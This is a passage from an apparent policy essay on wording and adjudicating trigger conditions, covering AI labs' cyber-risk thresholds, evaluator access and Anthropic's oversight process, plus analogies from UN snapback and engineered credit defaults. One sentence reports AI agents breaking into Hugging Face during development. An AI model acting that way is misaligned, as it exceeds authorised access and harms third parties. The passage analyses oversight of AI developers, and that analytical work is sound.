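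| "all severity levels" | Whether a model that finds only the worst flaws qualifies | At least one exploit in the top band of a named severity scale |
| "many" | Whether two systems are enough, or it takes twenty | At least 5 of 20 systems on a list fixed before testing |
| "hardened" | Whether installing every update is enough, or the system also needs specialist settings | A named configuration guide and version, with all updates issued by a stated date |
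| "critical systems" | Whether a web browser counts, or only things like power-grid controls | The same list of 20 systems |
| "without human intervention" | Whether a person may choose the target or restart a tool that has crashed | No human input between the first instruction and the working exploit, apart from restarts that the testers log |
| "high level desired goal" | Whether "take over this company's network" is already too specific | A fixed set of opening instructions, each naming a target and a result but no method |

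The numbers in the right-hand column are invented, and experts might want quite different ones.

Even specialists have trouble defining "hardened". Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges limited consensus on what counts as a security "best practice". Meta's policy does give an example, a corporate network with multi-factor authentication and every update installed. The word's meaning also changes over time. If defenders use AI to fix their software, a hardened system in 2027 will be harder to break into than one in 2025. A model could then become much more dangerous to everyone with older software without setting off the trigger.

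OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the company's phrase "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", but the two would classify some models differently. Someone who picks the target, checks in every few hours and discards the dead ends is surely intervening, but is not guiding each step. The paraphrase is easier to meet and arguably more sensible, since an attacker would willingly check in every few hours.

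Small words can also change what a condition covers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the High threshold requires "automating", when AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. But the words "including by" come before the automation, so a model that removes the bottlenecks in some other way could also count. Both readings are reasonable. A drafter can write "by" to make the list complete, or "by any means, for example" to leave it open.

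The hardest word to pin down may be "can", because it specifies neither a success rate nor a budget. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Performance improved as the models processed more text per attempt, up to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails on a small budget may well succeed on a larger one, so if a threshold doesn't state a budget, the tester can change the result by choosing one.

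A company can also create ambiguity by describing the same risk differently in two documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. A model could plausibly do that without meeting either threshold in the other document. Where two documents overlap, the company should specify in one of them which prevails.

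### Google DeepMind's "severe scale"

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from September 2025, defines its cyber threshold in terms of harm. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Uplift* is how much the model improves what an attacker can do.

"Sufficient uplift" means only uplift that leads to the harm, so readers who disagree about the harm will also disagree about whether the uplift is sufficient. A trial could define the phrase more precisely. Testers might recruit people of a stated skill level, let half of them use the model, and count the uplift as sufficient if that half completes a set attack at least twice as often as the other half. Amazon's policy gives part of such a definition by describing its "moderately skilled" attacker as someone with an undergraduate-level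 understanding of offensive cyber work.

The word "additional" needs a baseline, and Google DeepMind does better than OpenAI at providing one. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework compares the model with a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no comparison. OpenAI's biological threshold does include a baseline, the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could look harmless compared with the last one, and a long series of small steps would never set off the trigger.

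"Expected harm at severe scale" has at least two readings. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. One reader would say the threshold is met because the possible harm is enormous. Another would multiply the two numbers, get $500 million a year, and call that modest compared with the roughly $500 billion a year that cybercrime already costs, the estimate Anterola and colleagues use.

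The threshold for "severe" is just as unclear. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. If a model raised the yearly cost of cybercrime by 1 per cent through thousands of small frauds, it would add $5 billion. That total is five times California's figure, but none of the frauds would reach the figure alone. A usable definition would specify an amount, whether it applies per incident or per year, and whether to multiply it by its probability. Google DeepMind (2025) used the same phrase in its threshold for harmful manipulation, so one definition would clarify both.

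There is a reasonable case for this vagueness, since nobody has seen an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe and a rule written in 2025 might have measured the wrong thing. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyber operations but described the exact threshold as not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0 then dropped the category, so admitting uncertainty did not lead to a trigger either.

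A commitment can combine a number that fires the trigger automatically with a standard that lets the decider fire it in other cases. The European AI Act does much the same by pairing its compute threshold with a power to designate other models. The number limits how far a reluctant company can stretch the standard to avoid acting, and the decider can still respond to events the number misses.

### When a precise draft misses its own aim

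Anterola and colleagues propose such a number for cyber risk. Their lowest trigger fires when a model's rate of completing the 32-step attack is "distinguishable from zero". They fix the testing software, the number of attempts, and the budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. They also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

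That last condition adds nothing. With the method they name, the Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. A single successful run is therefore enough to set off the trigger, and the number of attempts in effect sets the threshold. A model that succeeds one time in fifty has an 18 per cent chance of setting it off in 10 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100.

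Requiring a lower end above 1 per cent would do what they seem to want, because a model would then need two successes in ten attempts to set off the trigger. A model that succeeds one time in fifty would do so only 1.6 per cent of the time. But the trigger would miss a model that succeeds one time in five 38 per cent of the time, instead of 11 per cent, so the drafter would probably want more attempts too. Their proposal is still much easier to check than "severe scale", because it includes enough detail for a reader to do the arithmetic and find the flaw.

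### A drafting checklist

The items below cover the gaps that cause most of these disputes. The example adapts the simulated network attack, with invented details.

| Item | What the text should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Exactly what the test applies to | The most capable version of the model, with listed tools and without its refusal training |
| Quantity | What the tester counts or measures | Complete 32-step attacks |
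| Unit | The scale, including any budget | Completions per 20 attempts, at 100 million tokens each |
| Data source and version | Who produces the figure, and with which edition of the test | A named institute, using version 1.0 of the network and of the testing software |
| Period | When the measurement counts | The 30 days before release, then every three months |
| Baseline | What the result is compared with | None, because the count is absolute |
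| Rounding | How to treat values near the line | Whole completions only, with 31 steps counting as none |
| Fallback | What happens if the source disappears | The institute names a replacement within 60 days, or the trigger fires |

A unit can mislead even when everyone uses the same word for it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is e raised to the power of the model's average surprise per token, measured in natural logarithms. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 2,600. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its average is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other splits it into 1,000, its average is 2.6 and its perplexity is about 13.5. A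 threshold of 10 would separate these equally good models. Dividing total surprise by the number of characters in a named text would avoid this.

The source of the figure would still be a problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

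The version of a benchmark matters for similar reasons. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite a top success rate of about 20 per cent on the full set, and 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software. The scores come from different models, so they don't show how much easier the subset is. But a trigger set at "50 per cent on CyberGym" would leave the parties to argue about which version applied.

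Rounding looks trivial until a borrower with a ratio of 4.04 points out that its covenant says 4.0 and that 4.04 rounds to 4.0.

Drafters most often neglect the fallback. For decades, loans and derivatives worth trillions of dollars set their interest by LIBOR, a rate based on what large banks said it would cost them to borrow. Many of the contracts were written for a gap of a day or two in LIBOR, and under some of them a permanent end would have frozen a variable rate at its last published value. Regulators phased LIBOR out after a manipulation scandal, and in 2022 Congress had to pass a law supplying a replacement rate for contracts that had no workable fallback. AI benchmarks become obsolete far faster than LIBOR did. Anterola and colleagues had already rejected one cyber benchmark because models were solving about 93 per cent of it.

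### Testing the draft on readers

Independent readers are better placed than the drafter to notice a second meaning in the wording, because the drafter already knows what it is supposed to mean. The drafter gives them the text and about 20 past and invented cases, without explaining the purpose. For each case, each reader decides alone whether the trigger fires and marks the words that led to that decision. For OpenAI's Critical threshold, the invented cases might include a model that breaks three browsers but no operating system, one that succeeds only once in fifty attempts, and one that needs a person to restart it every few hours.

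A drafter can measure disagreement by counting the pairs of readers who disagree on each case. Five readers form ten pairs. If they split four to one, four pairs disagree, and if they split three to two, six do. Suppose they are unanimous on 12 cases, split four to one on five and split three to two on three. Then 38 of the 200 pairs disagree, or 19 per cent. But all the disagreement is in eight cases, where 38 of 80 pairs disagree, or 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if readers tossed coins. The drafter should therefore report the borderline cases separately, since a long list of easy ones will make almost any text look clear.

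It also helps to have one reader argue that the trigger has fired and another argue that it has not, because the real parties will have lawyers doing the same. If both can make a decent case from the same facts, the words they disagree about need a definition.

Readers can agree on what a trigger means even when the trigger is wrong. Five careful readers of Jamaica's 2024 bond would all have said that it paid nothing for Hurricane Beryl. So the drafter should write down the right answer for each case before the readers start. If the readers agree with one another but not with the drafter, the wording is clear but the condition is wrong, so adding another definition won't help.

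## Who decides that the condition is met

Even when a condition is clearly worded, someone has to look at the evidence and decide whether it has been met. The possible judges differ in what they know, how fast they can decide and what they stand to gain from the decision.

| Decider | What it knows | How fast it can answer | Its interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committed party | Usually the most | Hours or days | Pays if the trigger fires |
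| The counterparty | What it can see from outside | Hours or days | Gains if the trigger fires |
| A calculation agent | The figures the contract names | Days or weeks | Little beyond its fee |
| An expert panel | Whatever the parties let it see | Weeks or months | Depends on who picks and pays it |
| A vote of members | What members share, plus their own intelligence | Days or weeks | Allies and rivals of the accused also vote |
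| A court | What the parties can prove | Months or years | Little |

A committed party's admission that the condition is met is stronger evidence than its denial. Suppose an AI company correctly reports 60 per cent of its dangerous models as dangerous, and wrongly reports 1 per cent of its harmless ones as dangerous. Of the earlier 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, it would report about 40 as dangerous, and 30 of those would be. The 960 it cleared would include 20 dangerous ones. Outsiders can therefore mostly believe a company that says its own model has crossed a threshold, but should be more careful when it says the opposite. A counterparty has the reverse bias, towards saying that the threshold has been crossed.

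A calculation agent has little reason to favour either side, but it can only apply the formula. AIR Worldwide followed the pandemic bond's formula in April 2020 and had to report that no payout was due. A panel, such as the committee of banks and investors that rules on credit default swaps, can use judgement, but its members may have interests of their own. Courts are the most independent but also the slowest. Fresenius called off its purchase of Akorn in April 2018 and got a ruling in October. That was quick for a trial of that size, but it would be far too slow for a model due for release the following week.

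A drafter can sometimes tie a trigger to a decision that an outside body makes for its own reasons. When one drug company buys another, the buyer may agree to pay more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a certain drug, and the agency has no stake in that payment. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the European Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

### When nobody can decide

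A panel may split, a vote may fall short, or a company may refuse to hand over its data. The commitment needs a default for these cases, and choosing that default is a separate decision from choosing who decides. Parties can spend months negotiating who sits on a panel without considering what happens if it deadlocks.

The rule for weighing misses against false alarms also applies to choosing a default for when a panel deadlocks. The test in the earlier example flagged 140 of the 1,000 models, of which 45 were dangerous. Suppose a panel reviews those 140 and deadlocks on one in five of each kind, leaving 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones undecided. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, then with the same panel and evidence, not firing by default is as bad as 180 false alarms (9 × 20), while firing by default causes 19.

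A default also determines who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds, so weak evidence counted against release. Companies that add safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a capability are applying the same default. The default should usually go against whoever controls the evidence, because otherwise that party gains by delaying or withholding it.

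Arms control treaties show how much the default matters. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, once it is in force, the Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on a request for an on-site inspection. At least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour, so 22 members could prevent an inspection by abstaining. After approval, the default would reverse. The inspectors would send a progress report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of the council voted to stop them.

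Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a challenge inspection that one member requests of another goes ahead by default. The Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The member requesting the inspection and the member to be inspected cannot vote.

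| Rule | If members do nothing | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban inspection | No inspection | 30 of 51 votes in favour |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 votes against |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | The sanctions return | 9 of 15 votes to keep them lifted, and no veto |

If 40 per cent of a council favoured an inspection, 35 per cent opposed it and the rest abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the test-ban rule.

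Yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States did not ask for one even in 2024, when it accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. A state that asks may have to reveal intelligence, and it can expect a request in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state ends up in a stronger position. A favourable default helps only after somebody makes a request, and here making one is risky. A drafter can avoid the problem by scheduling the check in advance, so that nobody has to make an accusation to start it. AI policies that require tests of every major new model already do this.

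### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the agreement and lifted the UN's sanctions. The Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its promises, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution.

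The drafters solved this with a mechanism called "snapback", which changed the question put to the vote. Any state participating in the agreement could notify the council of an issue that it "believes" to be significant non-performance. If the council did not adopt a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old sanctions returned. Since a permanent member could veto that resolution, Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions alone, even against the other 14 members. In effect, the counterparty decided whether the condition was met, based on its own belief.

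The first attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran failed in a dispute over whether the United States could start the process. The United States had left the nuclear agreement in 2018, but it sent the Security Council a notification to trigger the sanctions in August 2020, arguing that the council's resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the council's 15 members disagreed, and the council's president took no further action. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost every other government ignored the declaration. A sentence stating whether a party that leaves the agreement keeps its right to invoke the trigger would have prevented the dispute.

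By 2025, there was little doubt that Iran had exceeded the limits. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and the IAEA estimated that in mid-June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The right to invoke snapback was due to expire on 18 October. In July, Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its most highly enriched uranium.

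The three governments sent their notification on 28 August. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on terms for resuming inspections, but the governments considered this too little. South Korea, which held the council's presidency, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and two abstained. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow another six months failed by the same numbers. The sanctions, which included an arms embargo and a ban on enriching uranium, returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

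Iran, Russia and China called the notification void. They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to complain about Iran because those governments had broken the agreement first. In their view, the Europeans had failed to deliver the agreement's economic benefits after the American withdrawal and had kept some sanctions that should have ended in 2023. They also said the Europeans had skipped steps in the agreement's dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020 and had tried for years to resolve the dispute. Iran described its own breaches as a permitted response to the American withdrawal.

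The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. The trigger is a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance, and the notifier's own good conduct is not a condition. The objection about the dispute procedure is harder to dismiss, because under the agreement, notifying the council is the last step of that procedure, and the resolution has no provision for a state that reaches that step improperly. No court or panel had the job of deciding who was right. On 18 October, the three objecting governments told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired, and they treat the restored sanctions as having no legal force.

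No veto could stop the default, as its drafters intended, but it could not make Russia and China enforce sanctions they regarded as invalid. When the consequence of a trigger depends on other people's cooperation, the trigger also needs someone they accept to rule on disputes about procedure.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For several years, one of the most valuable contracts in the AI industry depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing $1 billion. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard in which almost every word is open to argument.

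VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's six board members would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that the resulting system would fall outside Microsoft's licence. Three of the six were OpenAI executives. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that this role was unusual for a board but probably lawful, and that Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission. Fortune found the same arrangement still in place in July 2024.

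OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, so the risk for Microsoft was a false alarm. The board was also less stable than its role required. A few days after VentureBeat's report, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a week he was back and most of the directors had lost their seats.

A numerical threshold offered some protection. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes reporting by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this threshold was added to the comparison with human work, and notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

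A $100 billion profit threshold is an odd measure of intelligence, because a fairly ordinary product could earn that much and a brilliant one might not. It makes more sense as protection for investors, who wanted to be paid before the licence ended. But the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits, which an accountant can't determine from last year's books, so somebody would still have had to accept a forecast.

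In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who decides whether AGI has been reached. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The companies also made less depend on that decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even after AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until verification. The announcement left out who would choose the panel and what definition of AGI it would apply.

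Verification suited this contract because OpenAI, the party that could declare AGI, wanted to do so. It was unlikely to keep quiet about AGI, so the panel only had to catch a premature claim. A safety commitment burdens the company when its trigger is met, which gives the company a reason not to declare it, so a panel that can act only after that declaration might never meet.

OpenAI's panel lasted six months, at least on paper. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but in April they amended the contract again. Payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft published the same terms. Neither announcement mentions AGI or the panel, and Willison and The Decoder concluded that the clause was gone.

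A date is about the easiest condition to verify, and both companies can now plan around it. But the payments no longer depend on the event, so OpenAI will keep paying through 2030, subject to the cap, whatever it builds before then. That tradeoff is reasonable for sharing revenue, but a safety commitment can't use a fixed date because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

### Who decides inside an AI company

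Most safety commitments leave the decision with the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) describes the process in unusual detail. Staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some redactions. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They share that decision afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

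If a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the two executives cannot decide alone, and the board and the Trust must both approve the report. A second decider is sensible here because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything.

According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers in April 2026. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. Before that, an outside review was compulsory only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and had significant redactions. That requirement remains, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the definition "a very high bar". The Trust can now request a review even when neither condition holds.

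The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot overturn the decision. They receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their findings may arrive 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic wants future reviews to take place before the board's. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Trust can appoint a majority of the board. This is the Trust's strongest power, but replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to dispute one model's test results.

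Employees are another check, since they may know that a determination is wrong long before an outsider does. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, they must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and *may* tell the public. An internal update it published in March 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

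This channel works best for reporting a skipped test or a missing safeguard. It works less well for bad judgement, because the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy. If an employee thinks the officer read a threshold too generously, that is a disagreement and may not count as noncompliance. Fewer people can now notice a problem, too. Until July, all regular staff received the full Risk Report. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown.

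### Outside deciders and embedded evaluators

The main argument for having an outsider decide is that the company has too much at stake. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. It writes in its policy that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably to have rules under which third parties judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

An outsider need not replace the company. Suppose the company declares 60 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of harmless ones, as before, and an outside evaluator with good access declares 80 per cent and 5 per cent. If their errors are independent and a miss counts as 20 false alarms, the costs over the same 1,000 models are:

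| Who can fire the trigger | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 20 | About 10 | About 410 |
| The evaluator alone | 10 | About 48 | About 248 |
| Either one | 4 | About 57 | About 137 |
| Only both together | 26 | Fewer than 1 | About 520 |

Requiring both parties to agree, as OpenAI and Microsoft arranged for AGI, does worst here. Letting either party trigger the commitment does best, although it gives the evaluator the power to impose large costs that it doesn't bear. A company might reasonably insist on a quick appeal, with the safeguards staying in place until it ends.

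One objection to letting outsiders decide is that they know too little. Evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use their models internally before release, and the risk depends partly on how well they monitor that use. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would gain from more access, but its examples support the objection. It proposes giving evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

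In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to do that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that these "embedded" evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. In the negotiations that followed, the companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Some of those secrets, such as how a model was trained, are also evidence about how dangerous it is. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

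Anthropic reached a compromise with METR within days. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

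That last provision is a good answer to the secrecy problem because it tells readers that an informed outsider thinks something important is missing, without revealing the secret. The other evaluators have weaker terms for now. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Evaluators who have access may still not be independent, because the companies choose them. The first evaluator Anthropic chose was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business is doing the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business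 with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own policy already bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company and requires the Trust to approve each reviewer. Applying the same rules to embedded evaluators would be a simple improvement.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

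The objection that outside evaluators are too slow is the easiest to answer. A company can react to a bad test result within hours, and it should not need an outsider's approval for an emergency stop. Outside judgement matters more for the decision to continue, which can usually wait a few weeks. An evaluator who is already on site also starts with most of the facts. The drafter can set a deadline for the evaluator's answer and require the safeguards to stay in place until the answer arrives, which gives the company a reason to hand over the evidence quickly.

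The pledges have mostly given outsiders more access and more freedom to publish what they find. METR can now publish its opinion that an Anthropic model has crossed a threshold, but under the company's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether it has. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report in an earlier review but agreed that the risk was low. A review that found the risk high would be a harder test of this arrangement, and the policy does not require Anthropic to do anything in response. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions. A drafter could give them more influence by specifying that an evaluator's published finding that the threshold has been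 crossed fires the trigger unless a panel appointed in advance overturns it within 30 days.

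## Preventing manipulation

People who gain or lose a lot from a trigger have a reason to influence it. Before finalizing the text, a drafter should list who gains if the trigger fires, who gains if it does not, and how each could influence the indicator.

| Indicator | Who gains if the trigger fires | Who gains if it does not | What they can do to the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure in a hurricane bond | The insured country | The investors | Nothing |
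| A missed debt payment | Whoever bought insurance against default | Whoever sold it | Reward the borrower for missing a payment, or lend it the money to make one |
| A bank's share price | Holders of bonds that convert into shares on generous terms | Existing shareholders | Sell or buy shares |
| The score on an AI capability test | People the model might harm, and rival developers | The developer | The developer can choose how hard to test |

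The list should include people outside the contract, because a party can pay them to act. Rough estimates of the cost and the gain also help. If somebody can move the indicator for $1 million and would gain $100 million from the result, they will probably try. Precise wording won't stop them, and from it they can learn exactly how far the indicator has to move.

### The homebuilder that agreed to default

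A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to pay its debts. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. Neither needs to have lent the borrower money, so many swaps are bets. In the standard North American contract, a missed payment of $1 million or more counted as a default once any grace period had passed. That seemed a reliable sign of financial trouble, because companies normally try hard to avoid defaulting.

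Companies can be persuaded to miss a payment deliberately. In 2013, the Spanish gaming company Codere paid interest two days late under an arrangement with the investment firm Blackstone, according to Quinn Emanuel's *ISDA's Proposed Rules Aimed At Manufactured Defaults* (2019). The best-documented case is Hovnanian, an American homebuilder that needed to refinance its debts and had little success finding lenders in early 2017. GSO, Blackstone's credit business, would buy swaps on Hovnanian and lend it money cheaply, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018). In return, Hovnanian would miss a payment so that the swaps paid out.

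GSO and Hovnanian carefully chose which payment Hovnanian would miss. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's 8 per cent notes, on which six months' interest is $1.04 million, just over the threshold. Hovnanian promised not to pay that interest on 1 May 2018, even though it had the money. It would pay all the noteholders except its own subsidiary, and the missed sum was too small to put the company in default on its other debts.

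The deal would also have made the payout larger. A swap seller owes more when the borrower's cheapest bond trades at a lower price, so Hovnanian agreed to issue new bonds that paid only 5 per cent and ran until 2040. Both sides expected these to trade well below face value. Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Said to Slash Its Position in Controversial CDS Trade* (2018) put GSO's swaps at $333 million. Swaps of that size would pay about $33 million if the cheapest bond traded at 90 cents on the dollar, and about $167 million if it traded at 50 cents.

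The investment firm Solus had sold $260.5 million of swaps because it thought Hovnanian was less likely to default than the market believed. It now stood to lose money even though Hovnanian could pay its debts. Solus offered Hovnanian a cheap loan that would go into default if Hovnanian missed any payment that triggered the swaps, but Hovnanian preferred GSO's terms. Both sides had tried to influence whether Hovnanian defaulted, although it was not a party to any of the swaps.

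Solus sued on 11 January 2018, alleging market manipulation. On 29 January, Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused to block the deal. She found that money could compensate Solus if it won later, and did not decide whether the deal was manipulation. Solus's expert witness, Robert Pickel, a former head of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes the standard contract, testified that the market needs a bright-line rule. He said a ban on engineered defaults would force the committee applying the contract to inquire into a borrower's intent. Swain thought the industry could find a way to change its own contract.

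Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May. By then the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives, had said it was looking into such deals. Solus and GSO settled on 30 May. Hovnanian paid the missed interest and kept the financing, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018). The swaps did not pay out, and the court never ruled on whether the plan was legal.

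### The 2019 amendment

To fix this, ISDA (2019) proposed in March 2019 that a company's missed payment should count only if it resulted from, or resulted in, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. The final text, ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019), appeared in July. The change took effect on 27 January 2020, after more than 1,300 firms had agreed to apply it to their existing swaps, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020). It does not apply to swaps on governments.

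Under the old rule, anyone with the payment records could tell whether the trigger had fired. Now a committee has to judge why the company missed the payment. At the time of the Hovnanian case, the committee had ten members from dealers and five from investors. ISDA's draft guidance lists warning signs, none of which is decisive on its own. Hovnanian's plan matches most of them: an arrangement meant to benefit a holder of swaps, a new bond likely to be the cheapest, enough cash to pay, and a missed payment that affects only an affiliate.

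ISDA admitted that the test is partly subjective, but saw this as an advantage because uncertainty about the payout can deter engineered defaults. Suppose an engineered default would bring in $100 million and cost $40 million in cheap lending. If the payout is certain, the scheme earns $60 million. If there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the committee will reject the default, the scheme loses money on average.

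Buyers with honest claims also face some of that uncertainty. To protect them, the draft lets the committee presume that a default is genuine unless there is evidence to the contrary. It also lets a company in real trouble agree to miss a payment, so that the swaps pay out, if this helps a genuine restructuring. Otherwise, creditors who hold swaps may block a rescue that would make their insurance worthless. The committee may therefore have to treat two deliberate defaults differently depending on their purpose, which is close to the inquiry Pickel had warned about.

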